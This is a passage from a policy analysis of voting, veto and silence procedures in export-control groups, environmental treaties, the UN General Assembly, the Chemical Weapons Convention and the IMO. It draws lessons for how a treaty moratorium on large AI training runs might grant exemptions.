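A moratorium could use similar levels for exemptions, with unanimous consent for the largest general-purpose models and a lighter procedure for narrow medical ones. That would leave reviewers more time for the requests that matter most. It would also make a model's classification very important, since its developer would want it in the easiest category. CoCom members often disagreed about which level of control applied to a product.

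### Going ahead without permission

CoCom's refusals were not legally binding. A government that could not accept one could declare a "national interest exception" and export the goods anyway. A State Department official told the OTA that governments did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first 30 years. By comparison, CoCom approved 4,423 exceptions from 1971 to 1975 alone. This suggests that the unanimity rule led few governments to defy CoCom openly, even though voting theory predicts that a state whose request fails will be tempted to do so.

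However, governments sometimes avoided the vote by not submitting a difficult case. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it instead raised the matter with other governments at the highest political level. American businessmen also complained that a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland could not have taken place under American controls. CoCom's figures leave out such cases, so they probably overstate the members' compliance.

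American aid had helped hold the system together in its early years. Under a US law, the Battle Act, countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Communist bloc risked losing that aid. The United States sometimes agreed to exceptions partly to avoid having to punish an ally, and it never ended anyone's aid under the law. Review can therefore also become a rubber stamp when the reviewer fears the consequences of refusing a request. An AI power could face the same pressure if it expected a close ally to go ahead with a training run regardless of the vote.

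By 1987 the National Academies' panel considered the unanimity rule "an unnecessary obstacle" to removing goods from the embargo list. One country's objection could force the others to keep controls they no longer believed in and might then enforce poorly. The panel wanted to keep unanimity for adding goods, but suggested a way to remove them with less than unanimous support. A moratorium's drafters would need to be careful in copying this. Removing a control on a computer and raising a cap on AI training both loosen the rules for everyone, but raising the cap could be much more dangerous.

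CoCom's past decisions on individual exceptions were not computerized or readily available to members, so a government reviewing a request could not easily check how the committee had treated a similar one. The panel proposed a file of precedents that recorded the product, the buyer and the decision. It also suggested publishing some details of approved and refused cases after perhaps six months, with commercially useful information removed, so that companies could see what CoCom was likely to accept before they applied.

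## Do qualified majorities in environmental treaties prevent vetoes?

No state can veto an exemption under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, because two thirds of the votes cast are enough to approve one. The treaty resembles a training moratorium more closely than the export-control groups do, because it stops production first and then lets its parties, now 198, jointly exempt uses that have no good substitute. But the parties have always preferred consensus, and by the summer of 2026 they had apparently never voted on an exemption. The two-thirds rule puts little pressure on an objector who doesn't believe the others might use it.

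### Tightening the schedule and granting exemptions

The protocol makes it harder to change a phase-out schedule than to grant an exemption. Changes to the schedule of an already controlled chemical are called adjustments. Under Article 2, the parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by "a two-thirds majority vote of the Parties present and voting", which must include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the other parties voting.

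In the original treaty, the second condition was that the states in the majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users a joint veto. The 1990 amendment, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that test with the two group majorities.

If all 198 parties voted and 150 of them were developing countries, those 150 could supply the 132 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but the adjustment would also need votes from 25 of the other 48. Twenty-four industrialised states could therefore block it, and so could 75 developing ones. Once adopted, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notification, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

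Exemptions fall under the general rule for matters of substance. UNEP's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* require a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions, and do not require separate majorities within groups of countries. The same 150 developing countries could therefore approve an exemption even if every industrialised state voted no.

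The book draft does the opposite and makes it easier to change the cap than to grant an exemption. Neither arrangement suits a moratorium very well. A moratorium's drafters would probably want the strictest approval rule for whichever decision adds the most risk, which could be exempting a very large training run or raising the cap for everyone.

They could borrow the group majorities, perhaps with one group for the states that lead in AI and another for the rest. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto. In a group of seven, four votes would be enough. Weighting votes by computing power would restore something like the protocol's original rule, which let the largest users block decisions.

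### How a strawberry grower got an exemption

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 1 January 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. Developing countries had until 2015. Treatment of goods for quarantine and before shipment was exempt, so governments didn't need the other parties' approval for it.

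A Californian strawberry grower who wanted a critical-use exemption applied first to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In its call for applications for 2006 and 2007, EPA (2004) asked for technical and economic information and encouraged growers in similar circumstances to apply together. The agency then put together a national nomination for the other parties to review.

The nomination went to the expert Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, which had 35 members and two co-chairs in early 2004. It checked whether the grower had a technically and economically feasible alternative. Under criteria the parties had agreed in 1997, states could permit new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. The committee's parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, passed its recommended tonnages to the parties, who decided at their annual meeting. If they approved,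 the American government still had to license the grower and was supposed to apply the criteria again.

This is a fairly complete model for exempting AI training. Developers would apply to their own governments, international experts would review the applications, and states would make the final decision. When the exemptions concerned soil fumigation, states never had to judge the technical questions themselves, but they depended heavily on what applicants told the experts.

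### The deadlock in Nairobi

The first round of requests was much larger than many parties had expected. By November 2003, twelve parties had submitted 95 nominations for a total of 14,903 tonnes of methyl bromide, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 15* (2003). The United States asked for 39% of its 1991 consumption (Congressional Research Service, 2004). That was roughly 9,900 tonnes, based on the 1991 figure of about 25,500 tonnes in EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

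In 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban, the United States could produce and import only 30% of the baseline, or about 7,650 tonnes of methyl bromide. It was therefore asking to use more in the first year of the ban than it could produce and import the year before.

When the parties met in Nairobi that November, the European Community, which negotiated for the EU's members, proposed limiting each party's exemptions to 30% of its former consumption. The American delegation replied that such a limit had no legal basis, and Canada thought it went beyond the treaty. Japan considered 30% too high. The United States, Canada and New Zealand also wanted exemptions that lasted several years, while Norway and Switzerland wanted annual ones. The expert panel also wanted annual exemptions, because longer ones might discourage farmers from adopting alternatives.

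Mexico, supported by Argentina and Guatemala, complained instead that their farmers would have to compete with American and European growers who still had the pesticide.

A small negotiating group met almost non-stop from Monday to Friday but failed to agree. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin account mentions no call for a vote. Instead, on the last day, the parties accepted a European proposal to hold an extraordinary meeting in March, the first in the protocol's history.

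If the parties never agreed, the ban would apply in full from January 2005. This put more pressure on the United States than on the Europeans, because it was the United States that needed a decision. But India Environment Portal's *The US and the EU clash again* (2003) reports that the United States warned it might override the treaty if it didn't get what it wanted. Even if a two-thirds majority had voted to refuse the American nomination, it could not have stopped American farmers from fumigating their fields.

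The Nairobi meeting dealt with medical exemptions far more easily. Seven parties wanted to keep using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, mostly in asthma inhalers. The EU and Switzerland asked why the United States had requested more CFCs than it had used in 2002. The American delegate answered that the amount allowed for the worst case in the supply of life-saving medicine, and the parties approved the request.

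They also agreed that future applicants should name the active ingredient, the intended market and the quantity, and say when they would stop applying. An industry association supported the phase-out because its members had already invested in alternatives. A narrow medical use with a plausible end date was much easier to approve than thousands of tonnes for farming, even though the same states decided both under the same rule.

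### What the parties approved in 2004

The parties met again in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004 and reached a compromise that gave each government one limit on how much methyl bromide its farmers could use and another on new production and imports. The two limits were the same for every country except the United States, which had a lower limit on new supply and had to make up the difference from existing stocks. No party's limit on new supply exceeded 30% of its 1991 baseline, so the Europeans got the cap they wanted, but not on use.

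The American limit on new supply was 7,659 tonnes. The United States also had to accept one-year exemptions, and the parties postponed its proposal for longer ones.

| Stage, for use in 2005 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Nominated, as counted in March 2004 | 15,838 |
| Recommended by the experts | 13,158 |
| Approved for use by the parties | 13,256 |
| Part of the approved amount that could be newly produced or imported | 12,153 |

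The first two figures come from UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004). The third is from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004), and the last is the sum of the eleven national limits it lists. Governments had also submitted nominations for another 2,584 tonnes in 2005, which were due for a decision that November.

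The experts cut the nominations by 17%. After the argument in Nairobi, the parties approved slightly more than the experts had recommended, partly because Spain won an addition for its strawberries. They did change the conditions, including the use of stocks and the one-year term.

Most of the scrutiny of individual requests therefore happened in the expert committee, and it was weaker than a 17% cut suggests. In October 2003 the experts classed 47 nominations, for 10,514 tonnes, as "noted", meaning that they could not work out why an alternative would fail but accepted the applicant's statement that it would. In Nairobi the parties told the experts to stop using this category and invited the applicants to send more information. By March the experts had recommended 44 of the 47 at least in part, for 8,511 tonnes, almost two thirds of the total they recommended for 2005.

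Some of those applicants may well have sent convincing evidence. But Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the committee, told the Montreal meeting that when the experts could not verify a claim, they gave the nominating government the "benefit of the doubt". Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many delegates were unhappy about this. Wrongly exempting a pesticide meant some avoidable damage to the ozone layer. An AI committee that gave developers the benefit of the doubt about dangerous capabilities would be taking a much bigger risk, and a two-thirds vote of states relying on its advice would not correct the error.

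Applicants also lobbied the experts. At the Montreal meeting, a representative of Californian strawberry growers asked for a larger allowance of 1,542 tonnes. Banks agreed with the request from the floor and said the figure deserved another look. The European delegate objected that other growers had no one there to argue for them. Banks then said he had not meant to endorse the number, and the parties sent the request back to the committee for its next meeting. The episode reflects poorly on the committee, but the other governments were at least there to see it.

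The exemptions also made it harder to tighten the rules for everyone else. The Europeans wanted developing countries to accept further cuts in methyl bromide before 2015. Several of those countries refused to discuss this until they knew how much the industrialised states would exempt for themselves. According to UNEP, they argued that governments could not persuade their farmers to give up the pesticide faster while farmers elsewhere were using more. The parties agreed only to consider further cuts, "preferably by 2006". States under a training cap would probably react the same way if the leading AI powers received generous exemptions in the first year.

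Over the following decade the exemptions shrank almost to nothing. The last US exemptions were for 2016 and totalled about 235 tonnes. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) shows that the preparatory agenda for the November 2025 meeting had no item on critical-use exemptions. Annual approval probably helped, because growers had to defend their requests every year. Better alternatives probably helped too, and the voting record doesn't show how much each contributed.

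The early generosity with exemptions did not last, which is reassuring about rubber-stamping. AI may not follow the same pattern, because farmers needed less methyl bromide as substitutes improved, whereas developers may want larger training runs every year.

### Does an unused vote still matter?

The official reports strongly suggest that the parties approved exemptions without voting. In 2004 UNEP recorded the exemptions for all eleven countries as a single decision and mentioned no vote. At a working-group meeting in July 2026, the official who introduced the agenda warned that the parties might have to vote that week on a committee seat. According to UNEP, she said it would be the first time in the protocol's 40 years that they had failed to find consensus. If she was right, no earlier exemption went to a vote. Her claim is slightly overstated, because the parties also failed to find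 consensus in Nairobi in 2003, but they postponed the matter instead of voting on it.

Supporters of voting rules argue that the option to vote leads to compromise even when no vote is held. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), an advocacy brief on the plastics treaty negotiations, says that this compromise usually comes without a vote. It gives the example of the 2023 high seas treaty, where one country had reservations about the text but chose not to call for a vote. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* similarly argues that states look for common ground because they want to avoid a vote.

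Suppose, for illustration, that a state values the current position at 0, a full proposal at −10 and a softened version at −3. If it has a veto, it rejects both versions and loses nothing. If the others can outvote it, and would pass the full proposal with probability q, it loses 10q on average by refusing to compromise. It should therefore accept the softened version whenever q is above 0.3. The pressure to compromise comes entirely from q, the chance that the others would really vote. A body that has gone forty years without voting may have a two-thirds rule but a q close to zero.

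Events in 2025 suggest that q was low. That November, Czechia sought a seat on the protocol's compliance committee. Many delegates supported it and a few objected, mainly because of a dispute over whether five Central Asian states belonged to the Eastern European group. The co-chair of the meeting spoke of "overwhelming support" for Czechia. According to UNEP's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers*, a simple majority in a secret ballot would have settled the matter. The co-chair instead proposed deferring the decision to an extraordinary meeting the following July, so the objectors could delay a fairly minor decision by eight months although they had no veto.

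The methyl bromide talks fit the theory slightly better. Twenty-nine states joined the EU and its fifteen members in declaring that they would limit the pesticide to strictly necessary uses. Together they had 44 votes, and 38 would have been enough to defeat any proposal if all 113 parties represented in Montreal had voted. The United States therefore had reason to fear a vote on its nomination alone, which may be part of why it accepted one-year exemptions and the limit on new production.

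But several sponsors of the declaration also wanted exemptions, and the European Commission (2004) acknowledged that some EU members were among those asking for far-reaching ones. Under the decision, seven EU countries received a combined 4,010 tonnes of new supply, most of it for Italy and Spain, so the Europeans could not vote down the whole package without hurting their own farmers. The rules allow any party to request a separate vote on part of a proposal, and a moratorium should probably require a separate vote on each large training run. Otherwise states could support each other's weak requests by combining them in one decision.

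A vote in Montreal might also have drawn attention to the lack of a quorum. The rules require two thirds of all parties to be present for any decision. The protocol had 186 parties at the time, so a quorum was 124, but only 113 were represented in Montreal. Consensus may have made this easier to overlook. A government that had just lost a close vote could have challenged the result on that ground.

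Tina Birmpili, then head of the protocol's secretariat, instead attributes the parties' usual agreement to trust among them, a sense of ownership, and informal workshops where delegates could discuss problems before negotiating the text (*Montreal Protocol at 30*, 2018). She is writing mainly about a 2016 amendment on gases that warm the climate, and someone in her position would naturally stress good diplomacy. Still, her account explains the long run of consensus at least as well as fear of a vote, which was never held. We can't tell which explanation is right from the Montreal record alone, because it includes no similar treaty in which states lacked the right to vote.

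### Rotterdam and Stockholm

Two chemicals treaties, the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, come closer to such a comparison because their memberships overlap heavily and their parties hold their conferences together. Rotterdam requires consensus to add a chemical to its list, while Stockholm allows a three-quarters vote as a last resort if consensus fails. Whaling states require the same share to change their catch rules.

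The two treaties differ in their rules on listing, since the general rules of their conferences are alike. According to factsheets by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, the parties to both treaties have never agreed on how to vote on matters of substance. SPREP also reports that a third treaty, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Dawn groups all three as treaties that allow majority votes, which is only partly right for Rotterdam. Its parties can adopt a treaty amendment or a new annex by a three-quarters vote, but a single objection stops them from listing a chemical.

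A Rotterdam listing requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept a chemical and gives the importer information about the hazards, but it does not ban the chemical. Even so, the parties have been unable to list chrysotile, or white asbestos, since it first came before them in 2006. The treaty's expert committee had found that it met the criteria. Producing and exporting countries have objected at successive conferences, and in 2025 the parties again failed to agree.

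Stockholm listings are far more demanding, because they require states to eliminate or restrict the chemical itself, which gives states more reason to obstruct them. When India opposed a ban on the wood preservative pentachlorophenol in May 2015, the other parties called a vote, and the listing passed with more than 90 in favor and two against. The decision still exempted the treatment of utility poles and cross-arms, as a concession to users.

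At the 2025 conferences, the Stockholm parties added the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids. The Rotterdam parties listed the pesticides carbosulfan and, in certain formulations, fenthion. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar, consensus at Rotterdam let through proposals that no determined state opposed and blocked one that several did.

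This is better evidence for a voting rule than anything in the Montreal record, because many of the same governments obstructed under one treaty and lost under the other. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chrysotile has large exporters with a lot to lose, while pentachlorophenol had few defenders left by 2015. The Stockholm parties' first vote, in 2015, also made the threat of later votes believable, which raised q in the earlier example. Members of an exemption council might do well to vote on something minor in its first year, to show that they will use the voting rule.

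### Can states vote to remove a veto?

Some parties to the Rotterdam Convention have tried to change its consensus rule for listing chemicals. In 2017 a group of African states proposed allowing three quarters of the parties to list a chemical when consensus failed. In 2023 Switzerland, Australia and Mali led a proposal for a separate annex for chemicals that met the criteria but lacked consensus. Neither proposal won enough support.

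The parties had been willing to vote in 2019, when they created a compliance committee by 120 votes to 6 after failing for some fifteen years to agree on one. Removing the veto was harder because every government could imagine a future proposal against one of its own exports. A state that wanted chrysotile listed might still want to be able to veto the listing of a pesticide it sold.

Even if the vote to amend the Rotterdam treaty had succeeded, the states that had blocked chrysotile could have stayed under the old rule. An amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the parties, and then binds only those that have ratified it. The drafters of a moratorium therefore have one good opportunity to choose a voting rule, before governments know which requests they will want to block. If they begin with consensus and plan to relax it later, the states that benefit from the veto will be able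 to keep it.

### What happens to the states that lose?

The Stockholm Convention limits the force of its majority rule by letting states that lose a vote avoid its result. A party can opt out of a chemical's listing by giving notice within a year. When joining the treaty, a state may also declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies each one. India had made this declaration, so the 2015 vote that banned pentachlorophenol for most other parties did not bind India unless it ratified the listing.

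Opt-outs like this make majority voting acceptable to governments that would otherwise insist on a veto. They also avoid some of the compliance problems that voting theory predicts, since no government has to carry out a decision it opposed. They do relatively little damage when the harm is proportional to the amount used. If thirty countries each use the same quantity of a toxic chemical and one opts out of a ban, total use still falls by 97%.

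An opt-out could weaken an AI training cap more than an environmental treaty if one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. If 29 of 30 states respect the cap, they provide less than 97% of the protection, because the remaining state can train without limit. That state would also be the one most likely to want a very large run, since a government with no AI industry would have no reason to opt out.

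Letting states opt out of decisions they lose would defeat the purpose of an exemption procedure in particular. A state whose request to exempt a training run was voted down could go ahead anyway, which would make the vote advisory. Likewise, if a majority lowered the cap, the outvoted states could keep the old one. But a state that voted against another state's exemption would gain almost nothing by opting out, since the exemption only requires it to leave the run alone.

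A treaty could include a harmless opt-out that lets any party refuse to host exempted runs on its territory, since this would only make the moratorium stricter.

The Montreal Protocol shows that states will sometimes accept majority decisions without an opt-out. Its adjustments bind even the states that vote against them, and every country has joined. But the protocol also gave them material reasons to stay. The parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and by 2018 the protocol's fund had contributed more than $3.8 billion to help developing countries comply, according to Birmpili. A moratorium could offer comparable inducements, such as access to advanced chips and a share in the benefits of exempted medical models. These would matter most to smaller states. The United States and China would be harder to keep in the treaty, and the American warning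 over methyl bromide shows that a powerful government can threaten to opt out even when a treaty gives it no right to.

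## How does a silence procedure work, and who can stop a proposal?

In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic kept the UN General Assembly from meeting, so the Assembly authorised its president to circulate drafts to all 193 member states in writing. *Decision 74/544* (2020) gave states at least 72 hours to respond. If no state broke the silence by objecting, the Assembly considered the draft adopted.

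A silence procedure starts when someone with the right to circulate a text does so. In the Assembly, the president held this right but first had to consult the General Committee, a steering group made up largely of vice-presidents and committee chairs. Whoever holds the right can prevent a text from being adopted by silence by not circulating it. In the OSCE, any state can stop the silence period from starting.

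The deadline then begins to run. Three days may be enough for a diplomat to check a short resolution with their government, but it would be far too short for a request to exceed an AI training cap, which might include all the training code. A moratorium could delay the start of the period until independent experts have reported on the request, so that governments have something short enough to read before the deadline.

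Before the deadline, a state can object, propose an amendment, ask for more time or stay silent. In UN sanctions committees, a request for more time has a formal status, called a hold. Without holds, a state that needs another week has to persuade the chair to extend the deadline, or object and take the blame for blocking the text.

A state can also let a text pass and put its reservations on record. In August 2020 the UN General Assembly approved a decision on Security Council reform by silence procedure. The Assembly's list *Decisions/Resolutions Currently Under Silence Procedure* shows that the president's letter announcing the result enclosed an explanation of position. The national statements about India's nuclear waiver served much the same purpose.

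A draft could survive an objection. Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) quotes the president's instructions, under which the president would announce that a state had broken the silence and could then send the draft and the objections back to the sponsors, a committee chair or a facilitator for more talks. Revised drafts could go through further rounds under the same rules, but any one state could block them each time.

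### From one objector to two thirds of a council

Other bodies have modified this design by changing how many objections it takes to stop a proposal and what happens once enough states have objected. The table starts with the rules that make it easiest for an objector to stop a proposal.

| Body and rule | What stops a proposal | Time to object | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO; Nuclear Suppliers Group and Australia Group between meetings | One member objects | Set case by case | No decision unless members reach agreement |
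| UN General Assembly, Decision 74/544 (2020) | One state breaks the silence | At least 72 hours | Talks, then possibly a new round |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV(5), changes to annexes | One party objects to the Executive Council's recommendation | 90 days | The next conference of all parties decides |
| Shipping pollution convention (MARPOL), Article 16(2)(f), changes to annexes | Objections from "not less than one-third of the Parties", or from parties with half the world's tonnage | At least 10 months | The change fails for everyone |
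| Civil aviation convention, Article 90(a), technical annexes | "a majority of the contracting States register their disapproval" | Three months or longer | The annex or amendment does not take effect |
| International Seabed Authority, 1994 agreement, recommended mining plans | Two thirds of Council members voting, with a majority in each of four groups | Normally 60 days | The Council rejects the plan |

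The procedures in the first two rows keep the consensus rule but take decisions in writing. The Australia Group, in which some forty governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, uses silent approval to finish business between meetings, as does the Nuclear Suppliers Group. For a technical change to a control list, this saves members months of waiting, and each keeps its veto.

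Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single party can block silent approval of a proposed change but cannot defeat the change alone. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it, and the 41-state Executive Council then recommends that the parties accept or reject it. If nobody objects within 90 days, the Council's recommendation takes effect. If any party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

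This model is attractive for exemptions because silence would confirm a recommendation to refuse a training run as well as one to approve it, so inattention would not always favour the applicant. Any government with doubts could also bring the file to a meeting without having to veto it. Its weakness is that the next conference may be many months away, and a developer with rented chips might give up before then.

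Under the shipping and aviation rules, by contrast, states vote before the silence begins. Two thirds of the parties voting at a meeting must adopt a MARPOL amendment, according to the treaty text on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties. In what lawyers call tacit acceptance, silence after the vote then replaces ratification, the formal consent that each government would otherwise have to send in.

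The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, devised tacit acceptance because governments were slow to send in their consent. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of its parties to accept each amendment. States adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect, mostly because governments hadn't got round to the paperwork, not because they opposed the safety rules. IMO's *Conventions* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time for an amendment to take effect under tacit acceptance.

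MARPOL's air pollution annex has 108 parties, and blocking a change takes almost the same number of them under either method. Under tacit acceptance, 36 parties must object in writing. Explicit acceptance requires 72 parties to accept in writing, so 37 can block the change by doing nothing. Getting 36 governments to object in writing is much harder than finding 37 that fail to reply. A handful of states with very large fleets could also block a change through the tonnage test, because together they could account for half of the world's shipping.

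A single party can still avoid being bound by the amendment if it declares, before the amendment takes effect, that it does not accept the change or that its express approval is necessary. This opt-out has the same drawback for an AI cap as those in the Stockholm Convention.

The aviation rule makes it almost impossible for member states to reject a proposal collectively. Under *The Chicago Convention* (1944), two thirds of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization must vote for a technical annex. The annex then takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, which today means 97 of 193. This may be sensible for runway markings, because any common standard is better than none and a state that can't comply can notify the others of how its practice differs.

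It would be strange to approve exemptions unless a third or half of states object, because silent states would then in effect vote yes. The earlier example of ten states showed how many unsound requests pass when states vote yes without reading the file. Tacit acceptance avoids this problem only to the extent that the states that vote first have examined the text.

### What passed in the General Assembly

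The UN General Assembly adopted dozens of texts by silence in 2020, and states blocked only a few. Its *Decision 74/571* (2020) lists the texts adopted between March and August, including resolutions on audited financial statements and on follow-up to a conference on the least developed countries. Another resolution, on global road safety, passed on 31 August.

The best-known failure came in the first week. According to UN General Assembly records, the president informed members on 2 April that a state had broken the silence on a draft "Declaration of solidarity" over the pandemic. Russia had sponsored the draft, which criticised sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. The same day, the Assembly adopted a rival resolution on solidarity that left out this criticism. One objection had kept a disputed political demand out of an otherwise popular message, roughly as supporters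 of a veto would want.

However, the low number of blocked texts says little about how much the states agreed. Sponsors who expected an objection could wait until the Assembly met again. At its meeting on 3 September, it voted on two contested resolutions, listed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions of the 74th Session*:

| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Partnership for Africa's Development | 132 | 31 | 16 |
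| People displaced from Abkhazia and South Ossetia, Georgia | 84 | 13 | 78 |

Any one of the 31 opponents could have stopped the first resolution under the silence procedure, and any one of the 13 could have stopped the second. The first resolution has a lower draft number than several texts that passed by silence in August, which suggests it was ready earlier and had to wait.

For five months, a body that normally decides by majority gave each of its 193 members a veto. This was a reasonable emergency measure, since most of the business was routine and the rest could wait. An exemption body that adopted a silence procedure for convenience would also be giving every member a veto, perhaps without noticing. If its treaty required a two-thirds vote, a single objection should send the request to that vote instead of defeating it.

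Some governments were wary of any replacement for meetings. In a later debate on how the Assembly should decide when it could not meet, one delegate complained that the proposed mechanism could not reproduce states' procedural rights under the ordinary rules, according to the UN General Assembly record. In a meeting, a delegate can ask a question, hear an ally's answer and move an amendment within an hour. A government reading a proposal alone has to decide whether its doubts justify a formal objection before it knows whether anyone shares them.

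### Two objections over Novichok

In March 2018, attackers in England tried to kill the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1, the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia responded with its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals.

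The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019, which started the 90-day period for objections. Russia objected on 9 April, a few days before the period ended. The same day, Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian proposal. According to CBW Events (2019), which reports on the treaty's meetings, these two objections sent both proposals to the conference in November, where states could vote on them if necessary.

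They did not need to. Russia circulated new information suggesting changes to the fifth group in its proposal, and the United States and Britain publicly responded favourably. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. This followed what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling". Member states had never updated the list before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019).

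The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified the parties, according to Costanzi Research. That was almost twenty months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the Western proposal would probably have taken effect in October 2019, so the objections added about eight months.

In return for the delay, the parties got a longer list of controlled chemicals and Russia's agreement to controls prompted by an attack for which Britain held it responsible. It is harder to judge whether the review improved the science, because Russia did not publish its revisions. The two objections on one day also look like bargaining, with each side holding up the other's proposal until its own could pass. Still, the possibility of a vote must have weakened Russia's position, because Russia could not keep Novichok off the list by objecting alone and risked losing its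 own proposal.

One case doesn't show how the clause would handle a steady flow of requests. If an AI power objected to every exemption for a rival, each one would go to the conference, and the silence procedure would save no time. Drafters could provide for a special meeting within weeks of an objection. They could also require objectors to give technical reasons, but a determined government can always produce some.

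### A fight over what silence means in shipping

In 2025, opponents of new climate rules for ships tried to change the default instead of gathering enough objections. The rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, would limit the emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The IMO's environment committee approved a draft in April and met again from 14 to 17 October to adopt it as an amendment to MARPOL.

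On the Wednesday of that week, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit with explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports both sides' arguments. The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that such a divisive and expensive measure needed the slower process, and the United States accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and EU states wanted to keep the existing rule. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". Supporters also pointed out that they had designed the framework around tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this before.

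The acceptance procedure mattered because the draft contained fixed dates. Under tacit acceptance, the rules would have taken effect about sixteen months after adoption, shortly before the first monitoring year began on 1 January 2028. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipping industry association BIMCO, explains that explicit acceptance could have delayed entry into force well past those dates or prevented it. BIMCO could not rule out that, after such a delay, some requirements would have applied retroactively.

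MARPOL lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties voting. According to the IMO, committees decide most other matters by a simple majority. If that rule covered the choice of acceptance method, a bare majority could have severely weakened a measure that two thirds had just approved. The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found that most speakers favoured the existing rule, but people close to the talks told Lloyd's List that the framework could be at risk if the question went to a vote.

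On the Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. The law firm King & Spalding counts another 29 states as abstaining or absent. The framework might well have failed even without the dispute over acceptance. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption and divided the same way, the 49 in favour would have fallen far short of the required two thirds. However, some of the states that voted for the delay may not have opposed the framework.

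The adjournment also held up three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including one on air pollution in the Northeast Atlantic. The committee adopted new measures for that area in spring 2026, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) describes, but did not adopt the framework.

Members had set aside 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned extraordinary session, the only session at which states could adopt the framework. On 30 November the IMO gave that day to the committee's regular meeting instead, which ruled out a vote (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for this second deferral and noted that most countries supported the framework's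 core design.

The committee instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which it would negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would at first replace the two levels of emissions targets with one, and would let companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into a common fund. Tonga warned that this only postponed the main disputes.

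The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and carry out the rules later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That is a fair concern for rules that governments must enforce on their own ships. But the decision also meant that a minority obtained a weaker text and a long delay without collecting the 36 objections needed to block the rules under tacit acceptance.

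The treaty has states choose between tacit and explicit acceptance when they adopt a text, so the choice remains open, and opponents can raise it again whenever a text comes to a vote. BIMCO was somewhat reassured that the 2025 meeting had decided nothing and so set no precedent.

I find it hard to dismiss the American argument entirely.

Governments joined MARPOL to prevent pollution, and many did not expect their silence to commit their ships to paying into a large new fund. Exemptions from a moratorium raise this problem less, because they impose no duties on other states. The worry with exemptions is safety. For drafters, the main lesson of the shipping dispute is that the treaty should fix whether silence counts as acceptance, because states that can choose case by case will fight over it whenever the stakes are high.

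### When the Council can hardly say no

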